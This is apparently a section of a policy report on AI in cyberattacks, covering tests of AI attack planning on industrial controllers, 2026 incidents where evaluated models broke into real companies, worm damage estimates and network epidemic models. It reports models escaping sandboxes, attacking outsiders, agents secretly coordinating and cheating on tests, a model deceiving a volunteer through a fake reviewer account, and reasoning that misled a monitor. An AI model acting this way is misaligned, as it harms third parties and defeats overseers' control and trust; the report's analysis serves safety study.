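Frenos tested how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The company gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach particular goals. The models made 2,520 attempts to write complete plans. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time, according to Sabin. The success rate was 36 percent for the best foreign open-weight model and 5 percent for the best American one.

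If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, so chance cannot explain such large differences. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or refused to help. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about safety, because a model that refuses may become dangerous once someone removes its safeguards, as users of open-weight models can.

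A plan on paper also leaves out most of what can go wrong. The attacker still has to get into the network, the equipment may not match its description, and staff may notice and switch to manual control. In the test, the models received information that a real attacker might need weeks to collect. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas believes better supporting software could have raised the scores. Frenos earns money by testing industrial systems for weaknesses, so it benefits if operators find the results frightening. The study is somewhat more credible because Frenos published low scores for seven of the ten models.

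Forescout's test, which it reported on 1 September, used a real controller. The researchers already had a working exploit for one model of controller and asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. The target was not one of the Rockwell models attacked in July. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the device but failed to take it over. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a session that lasted about eight and a half hours and cost $536, while a researcher corrected its mistakes and steered it away from dead ends.

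Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, so the test is poor evidence that AI lets a beginner attack a controller. The researchers also had the device on their desk and could try again after every failure, while an attacker who repeatedly crashes a utility's controller is likely to attract attention. Forescout sells security products, but it was candid about how much help Claude needed.

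The test probably understates what newer models can do. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and never succeeded on the harder set of browser tasks, which Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3 sometimes completed. Those tasks involved ordinary software, so they do not show how well the newer models would handle a controller.

After Claude adapted the exploit, the researchers asked it to build a program that would let them keep controlling the device remotely. Claude permanently destroyed the controller while testing its ideas. An attacker who only wanted to spy on a water supplier could make the same mistake, and the supplier would have to find a replacement before it could run that pump automatically again.

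## AI models that broke into real companies during tests

The controller that Claude destroyed belonged to the researchers testing Claude. In other tests in 2026, AI models broke into computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have confirmed such cases. Unlike the operator of exploit_agent, the people running these tests did not mean to attack outsiders, so the cases are the best public evidence of how an AI agent can attack the wrong target.

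### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found its incidents by checking the records of 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three break-ins. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth in a much longer assessment of how the models had behaved.

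All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security testing company, with a fictional company as the target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but did not tell them which systems were off limits. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a user of the fictional company's chat program. After its attacks on the intended machine failed, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company's website. It did this in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' records and deleted a user's account.

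An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another configuration error kept the exercise running, and it tried to stop seven more times. In the same run, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

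Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident, the earliest of the first three, and about seven months to find the one from January. The two victims it had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed anything.

### How Mythos 5 took the internet for a simulation

The Opus 4.7 break-ins did the most damage, but Anthropic worried more about the remaining case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model reached the internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions. It soon settled on a plan to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get ready-made code, and wait for the fictional company to install it.

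PyPI's registration page had protection against bots, and the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that certified the websites' identities and the systems gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so it can mistake the correct date for a false one.

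The model then took more than a thousand actions trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for money to buy one. Few exercises would require these steps. When it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them exposed its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. It mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

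In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September it admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. By then its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response that the original had received from outside, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the responses probably came from real systems, while the original had clearly labelled only about 1 percent as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies did not see the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may come from the original's ordinary trust in its instructions.

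In another experiment, the researchers reran the model from just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. In about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, the model then wrote that the target might be real, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time, as before. Only telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. So the model often went ahead even after noticing that it might be attacking real people.

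Anthropic judged this reckless but found that in all four incidents Claude worked alone, kept to the exercise it had been given and did not hide evidence of its actions. Tools for examining the model's internal state gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers the evidence inconclusive.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was larger. Its models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit a given piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part.

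The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages and began dividing up the work. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other services. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found it. The attack did not improve their scores.

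These agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for part of a simulation. One wrote that they were attacking an unrelated outside service and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The Decoder put OpenAI's delay at a week or more, but OpenAI later said that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, almost two months earlier. It said the managers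 who handled a related outage in July did not understand what this meant.

OpenAI says the break-in happened because the models had learned to cheat on tasks and rarely gave up on impossible ones, and because the company had not applied its usual monitoring to the test. It believes this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Meta, Google and the British government's tests

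Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. According to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement brief and vague. The statement omitted what Meta had told the model and how long the break-in went undetected. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account.

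Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, during another capture-the-flag test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and found exposed login details in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no data and attributes the break-ins to human error. Google knew about the break-ins by July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that it didn't need to make them public because they had done no harm. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, also records an OpenAI model that attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of Irregular's fictional target.

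In late July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access during 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In 19 of those attempts, agents took actions online that AISI had not approved. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. When someone warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the denial. AISI knows of no harm that resulted. Anthropic found that Claude concealed nothing in the company's own four incidents, but the same model tried to deceive people in AISI's test.

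### How an agent hits the wrong target

Suppose Norland's cyber unit tells an AI agent to disable the computers at Sudland's ammunition depot, but the depot's staff happen to switch them off that evening. The agent searches nearby addresses, finds a clinic's server, mistakes it for part of the depot and wipes it, though nobody in Norland wanted to harm the clinic. Anthropic's research model made much the same mistake when its target shut down, but it was stealing information rather than wiping a server, and it eventually stopped.

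The unit might not find out for a long time. Anthropic and Irregular thought their tests were sealed off, even though for months they had records that showed otherwise. An army may have only partial records from a tool working inside an enemy network, and less time to read them.

The tool's own reports may also mislead its operator. Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated, repeating what Anthropic had wrongly told it. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A commander who reads only an agent's summaries could be misled in the same way.

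A model can make such mistakes even when it has evidence that a target is real. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but assumed from the site's name that it belonged to the exercise. When researchers reran the incident with added proof that the company was a long-established business, the model continued about as often as before. A notice on the site that access was forbidden cut the rate from 69 percent to 23 percent, and the remaining activity was mostly harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator stopped the model completely. A military tool would therefore need a clear statement of what it may attack as well as good information about where it is. The law of war would determine whether an army that omits such limits breaks its legal duty to foresee and restrict the effects of an attack.

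The Hugging Face case is also relevant to escalation. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew that a test was the cause. Hugging Face called the police. A government that found a similar intrusion in its missile command during a crisis might blame its enemy, and the country responsible could sincerely deny involvement.

### Human error or a fault in the models

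Many people blame the testers. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the incidents were containment failures and that ordinary security precautions still decide the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes a similar view of Anthropic's incidents, because the company had accidentally given the models false information. Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, so its mistakes account for a large share of the known cases. The exercises also gave the models no good way to stop. When Anthropic reran the research model with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model used it every time, within four steps of losing its target.

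But models differ in what they do with an open connection. Anthropic ran each model 150 times through a simulated exercise that it could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The exact rates mean little, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the surroundings really were simulated. The differences between the models are more informative, since all faced the same kind of exercise.

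Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. It released the version trained without these exercises because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has not found a single root cause.

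The AISI and OpenAI cases also suggest that configuration was not the only problem. AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose, and OpenAI's models broke through its controls. The testers' errors explain how Claude could reach strangers' computers, but not why it attacked them. Better isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, and it is easier to achieve than a model with perfect judgement. In a war, however, a cyber tool must reach real systems, so the model's judgement matters more.

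### How much the incidents can prove

Most of what is known comes from the companies responsible, which have the records but also choose what to publish. Google at first chose to publish nothing. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its mind between July and September, but the change also shows how unreliable a company's first account can be. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the evidence, and its staff could not check every result.

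METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of OpenAI's incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. Anthropic gave METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including to records from outside the period of the incidents.

The known damage is small compared with that from WannaCry or the attacks on water suppliers. Such break-ins also seem to be rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four. But most of the tests gave the models no chance to reach the internet, so the search doesn't show that models nearly always behave well when they reach it by accident.

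Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on. This is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about military use. An army would also tell its model to attack, and would want one without safeguards that make it refuse, so in that respect the tests are closer to military use than to ordinary use.

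### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its search turned up the first suspicious records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the conditions for restarting them. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, an automated monitor now blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved. OpenAI's experience supports checking that exercises can be solved. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face attack.

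Anthropic also asks testers to replace claims about the environment with instructions, such as changing "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet." If a configuration error leaves the model connected, the claim becomes false and the model may conclude that the connection is fake, but the instruction still applies.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for people, but Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, and at that pace the agents would take almost 150 more before the deadline. Google told the affected companies about the break-ins and revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini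 Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

After the August measures, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Claude agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. The suspension protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave online.

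An army could rehearse an attack offline too, but it could not carry out a real one offline. It would have to rely on telling the agent its limits, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that telling it once is not enough. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier.

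## An estimate of the damage from AI-assisted worms

The known damage from AI agents in 2026 is far smaller than the damage from the NotPetya worm, which cost perhaps $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimated that if AI let many more people build worms like NotPetya, it could add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so $2 billion a year could mean a one-in-five chance each year of losing $10 billion. The estimate covers only economic losses from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines.

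### Why the exploit may be the main obstacle

The estimate depends on the claim that one part of a worm, the elite exploit, is much harder to make than the rest. An elite exploit, such as EternalBlue, gives an attacker full control of a machine without any action by the victim. Halstead and Righetti count an exploit as elite only if it also works on more than 10 million machines. A worm that has to wait for people to open a file spreads more slowly, which gives defenders time to warn them. A worm without administrator privileges may be unable to destroy backups.

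The main evidence is that WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared soon after the NSA's exploits leaked. Earlier worms are further evidence. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of machines. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers in 2000, and by one estimate a single person wrote it in two weeks. Microsoft then began filtering email and made automatic patching the default, and major worms by lone hackers stopped. Halstead and Righetti infer that plenty of people would still release a worm but no longer can. Their dataset has only 17 worms and its damage figures are unreliable, but the decline is consistent with Microsoft's changes.

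Market prices also suggest that the exploit is the hard part. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while a program that encrypts or wipes files, like those in the 2017 worms, sells for about $1,000. If ordinary hackers could make elite exploits, competition would push the price down. But the high price partly reflects government demand, and EternalBlue may have cost the NSA less than $1 million to develop.

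Halstead and Righetti also looked for elite exploits in a Google list of zero-days that attackers had used. In a preliminary count, made with an AI model's help, they counted about nine between 2020 and 2025. States and spyware companies had developed nearly all of them. Orange Tsai, a prize-winning security researcher, and his team found the flaws behind one, so a few exceptional people outside those organisations can do this work.

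All this is good evidence that elite exploits are scarce, but weaker evidence that a destructive worm needs one. An attacker might combine many weaker exploits, infect people through popular websites, or build a worm that changes its methods as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge these possibilities but leave them out, so their estimate could be too low.

### How the model works

The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that its members can build a destructive worm, and the chance that at least one of them would release it within a year if able. Multiplying these gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then:

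1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage from the first attack. The model excludes later attacks because the first might either frighten defenders into patching or inspire imitators, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The table gives the estimates for a world without further progress in AI. Each cell contains three percentages: the authors' estimate, the median from the cybersecurity experts they surveyed, and the median from "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

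| Attacker | Can build the exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one would attack if able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Individual professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
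| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

Everyone agrees that the attackers most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. They disagree most about how willing organised groups are to release one. Halstead and Righetti give a low figure because criminal gangs try not to attract too much attention. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected about 10 million machines but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had become too well known. Terrorist groups might be less cautious, but none is known to have released a major worm.

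Multiplying these medians gives a yearly chance of attack of about 4 percent for the authors, 26 percent for the superforecasters and 38 percent for the experts. These figures are rough because the method ignores the spread of answers within each group. For comparison, there have been two such attacks since 2009, a rate of about 13 percent a year. Most of the experts' 38 percent comes from their belief that the most powerful states are fairly likely to release a worm.

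War would make that more likely. Halstead and Righetti assume a 20 to 50 percent chance that one of the most powerful states would release a destructive worm if two of them went to war. They give such a war at most a 4 percent chance in any year, so the possibility of war adds little to their annual estimate. The 20 to 50 percent figure is more relevant to the ICRC's question, which is what happens once a war has begun.

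The damage from one attack is also very uncertain. The upper limit of $150 billion is based on the Lloyd's insurance scenarios. The lower limit is $10 billion in one chapter and $1 billion in another. The top of each final estimate's range is therefore 10 to 100 times the bottom.

### What the survey respondents expected

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December 2025 and January 2026.

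Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that a quarter of individual professional hackers could find the necessary flaws and build elite exploits, given three months of full-time work and access to the best AI models. They also had to assume that anyone could download these models and that the models had no safeguards.

Under these assumptions, the median expert put the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41 percent, 3.5 times the chance without the AI advance. The median superforecaster said 15 percent, three times the figure without the advance. The median estimate of expected damage from all destructive worms that year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

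Halstead and Righetti find even the starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, since the historical average is on the order of $1 billion a year. The high figures may partly reflect how people handle tiny probabilities. The median respondent in both groups gave about a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance, so the totals deserve less trust than the finding that AI would multiply the risk several times.

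The estimate also depends heavily on whether AI helps build the rest of the worm. Suppose individual professionals have a 25 percent chance of being able to build the exploit, and there is an 85 percent chance that at least one of them is willing to attack. If AI also does the remaining work, the estimated chance of an attack from this class is 21 percent a year. If the professionals have to do that work themselves, with the 8 percent chance of success that Halstead and Righetti assign, the figure falls below 2 percent. The authors expect an AI model that is good at exploits to be good at writing worms too. This is plausible because both are programming tasks, and current AI models are very good at programming.

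### An invented example

The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable and does not account for how many people are in it. But if ten hackers are willing to attack and each has a 25 percent chance of being able to, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent, provided their chances are independent. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that it might have been better to include the number of attackers.

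All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 hackers and AI enables 25 percent of them to build a destructive worm. Each of those 250 has a 0.1 percent chance per year of deciding to release one, and each attack causes $10 billion in damage. The expected number of attacks is 250 × 0.001 = 0.25 a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 percent, so the expected damage from the first attack in a given year is about $2.2 billion.

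The next table changes only the share of capable hackers who are willing.

| Willing each year | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one | Expected damage from the first | Expected damage from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.025 | 2.5% | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 22% | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | 2.5 | 92% | $9.2 billion | $25 billion |

When willingness is low, multiplying it by ten multiplies the expected damage by almost ten. Once an attack is nearly certain, additional willing hackers barely change the expected damage from the first attack, but they still increase the total. The total in the last row is probably too high, because hackers using the same AI model may find the same flaw, and the first attack would lead people to patch it.

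No survey can measure whether one capable hacker in a thousand would release a worm, or one in ten thousand, but past worms give some guidance. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine worms that lone hackers released with destructive motives between 1998 and 2005, or roughly one a year. If AI made worms as easy to build as they were then, a similar rate would fall between the last two rows of the table.

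The number of hackers matters just as much. Survey respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals. With 10,000 hackers instead of 1,000, a willingness of 0.1 percent gives the same result as the bottom row.

A war could raise willingness quickly. Hackers who would never attack a hospital for money might release a worm against a country they hate, and may expect their government to protect them, so the ICRC's concern about civilian hackers fits the model. If a war increased willingness from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of at least one attack would rise from 22 to 92 percent, even if AI did not improve.

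### Safeguards and early access for defenders

Halstead and Righetti also asked how two policies would change the risk compared with letting everyone download the model. Under the first, the company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and blocks attempts to get around the refusals. Under the second, selected defenders get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else can download it. These defenders are Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations that find flaws for a fee.

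The median respondents in both groups thought either policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled hackers, because skilled attackers could get around the safeguards, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough to repair so much software, and some thought the later release would cancel much of the benefit.

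Project Glasswing has since been a rough test of early access. Its head start of less than five months was too short for maintainers to repair most of the reported flaws in open-source software, so the respondents were right to doubt that four months is enough for such software.

But early access may work better against worms. An elite exploit has to target very widely used software, and much of that comes from rich companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which can write patches quickly and install them automatically. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of patches for such software are now installed within two weeks to three months. They expect a powerful new model to increase the risk during that period. Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions they have checked with AI.

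They conclude that AI companies should test whether their models can develop elite exploits and, if they can, consider safeguards. There is little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at $1 billion, while OpenAI's safety policy tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

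In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Toronto, tested the kind of worm that the GovAI estimate leaves out. Their worm uses an open-weight AI model to examine each machine and work out how to attack it, rather than carrying a fixed set of exploits. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the worm runs it on machines it has already taken over, so no AI company can cut the worm off.

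The researchers released the worm in a closed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They had given the machines flaws that are common in company networks. In each of 15 runs, the worm operated for seven days without human help. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. They may have divided by the 31.3 flaws that the worm identified on average, which gives 73.8 percent.

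The worm relied on known, unpatched flaws and on mistakes such as reused passwords, and it used no zero-days. Three of the flaws became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm developed exploits for them from published security advisories. This strongly suggests that attackers don't need sophisticated exploits. Patching is also less effective against such a worm, because it can look for another flaw when one is closed.

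But the worm was slow. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a web page about the experiment, Guan and colleagues say it took about five days to reach half the network because the model had so much work to do on each machine. That is roughly one doubling in infections every 30 hours, compared with about every 1.2 hours for WannaCry. Defenders would have days to notice the worm, and it made no attempt to hide. The network also had no internal barriers, which made it unusually easy to cross.

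The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a worm can work, but weak evidence of how far it would spread in a real company. A criminal could add ways to hide it, and newer models would probably make it faster. Other researchers cannot easily check how much difference a better model would make, because the Toronto team has withheld the code and the name of the model it used. Withholding these details is a reasonable precaution, and the team is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access.

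Guan and colleagues argue that such worms would make attacks on ordinary targets worthwhile, because each new infection costs the attacker nothing. A small charity's computer might hold nothing of value but still help the worm reach the next victim. These attacks could also be harder to stop, because each infected machine that is powerful enough can run its own copy of the model, and shutting down one machine does not stop the rest.

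An attacker could instruct such a worm to leave hospitals alone, whereas WannaCry had no way to spare them. Every copy would then have to identify correctly where it was. In the 2026 tests, several AI models failed to do this and attacked real companies that they mistook for part of an exercise.

### How far to trust the estimate

The survey is the weakest part of the estimate. The expert figures for capability and willingness come from four people, so a single different answer could change the median a lot. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on earlier drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other. Nobody can score most of their forecasts, because they concern an imaginary study.

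In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and let them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. On average, the experts saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even with practical safeguards. But this category combines malware with biological and autonomous weapons, so the result is of little use for estimating the damage from worms. The GovAI survey's question is much more useful here, although far fewer people answered it.

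Halstead and Righetti also make the pessimistic assumption that defenders gain nothing from AI. They discuss those gains at length but found them too uncertain to include in their model. The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year is therefore better read as applying to the first months after a powerful AI model becomes available than as a lasting annual cost.

AI has already progressed faster than some of the survey's forecasts. In the report's summary, the median expert expected the imagined capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts now appear conservative. Mythos Preview built an exploit that took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim. This fell short of Halstead and Righetti's definition only because too few computers use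 FreeBSD. They could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would make their assumption true.

GLM-5.3 now comes close to such a model. But its best-documented exploits attack web browsers, so the victim still has to visit a page, and experienced researchers ran the tests. The results therefore do not show what a quarter of ordinary professional hackers could do with it in three months. A company or government could test this by giving the model to a group of such hackers and counting how many succeed. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume the capability is still years away.

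Even a perfect estimate of economic damage would answer only part of the ICRC's question, because it would leave out deaths, illness and the risk of a wider war. It would also give little weight to people in poor countries, where the same disruption costs fewer dollars. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this problem in their discussion of NotPetya. Most of the infections were in Ukraine, but the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate implies that the country lost only about $560 million. A worm that closed hospitals in a poor country at war could kill many people but add little to the total economic damage worldwide.

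## How the layout of a network changes the damage

The damage a worm does depends partly on how the machines it reaches are connected. The ICRC worries most about complex, interconnected systems. The mathematics of epidemics helps to show which connections are dangerous, and a network with few links can be more dangerous than one with many.

### When an infection dies out

Suppose malware spreads along every link in a network at a rate b, and staff clean each infected machine at a rate d. If b is 0.05 per day, an infected machine has about a 5 percent chance each day of infecting any particular neighbour. If d is 0.3 per day, staff take a little over three days on average to clean a machine. A cleaned machine can be infected again, for example if staff restored it from a backup and forgot to patch it.

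Researchers who study epidemics in networks have shown that the infection dies out quickly if

b/d < 1/L

where L measures how well the layout carries an infection. Formally, L is the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of linked machines and a 0 for every other pair. There is a way to find it without algebra. Give every machine a score of 1, replace each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, and keep repeating this. L is the factor by which the scores grow per round in the long run.

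In a ring where each machine has four neighbours, every score goes from 1 to 4 and then to 16, so L is 4. In a network where 100 machines connect only to one hub, the hub has a score of 100 after one round and the others still have 1. After two rounds every machine has 100. The scores grow a hundredfold every two rounds, or tenfold per round on average, so L is 10.

While few machines are infected, the infection grows or shrinks at a rate of about bL − d per day.

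| Network | b/d | 1/L | What happens at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, four neighbours each | 0.17 | 0.25 | Shrinks about 10% a day |
| Hub with 100 machines | 0.17 | 0.10 | Grows about 22% a day |
| Same hub, repair rate doubled | 0.08 | 0.10 | Shrinks about 10% a day |

A ring of 101 machines has 202 links, about twice as many as the hub network, yet it is safer. The hub can catch the infection from any machine and pass it to all the others. A ring of a million machines still has an L of 4, but a hub with 10,000 machines attached has an L of 100. The owner of that hub network would have to clean infected machines in less than five hours on average to stay below the threshold.

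Above the threshold an infection may persist, but it can still die out by luck. If only the hub of the smaller network is infected at first, the infection has about a 40 percent chance of never returning to the hub after the first clean-up.

The owner can also get below the threshold with less work than doubling the repair rate everywhere. One way is to clean the hub in a day on average and the other machines at the old pace. Another is to split the network into three separate groups of about 33 machines, each with its own hub. This second option illustrates the reasoning behind segmentation, the practice of putting barriers between parts of a network.

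By the same arithmetic, clean-up alone can stop a worm if the average repair takes less than about 1.4 times the worm's doubling time. WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours, so staff would have needed to clean each machine in under two hours on average. The University of Toronto's experimental AI worm doubled roughly every 30 hours, so staff would have had almost two days per machine.

### How a backlog strengthens the links

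*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, June 2026) presents a model that connects this threshold to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. In the model, an organisation is a network of systems joined by links of trust, such as a shared administrator password. Programmers keep adding new flaws, AI multiplies the rate at which people find them by a factor k, and staff can repair only a limited number at a time. For example, if a team can repair 20 flaws a week and would receive reports of five without AI, its backlog starts to grow once k passes four. Faghani also assumes that overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent flaws, and that attackers with AI need less time to write exploits.

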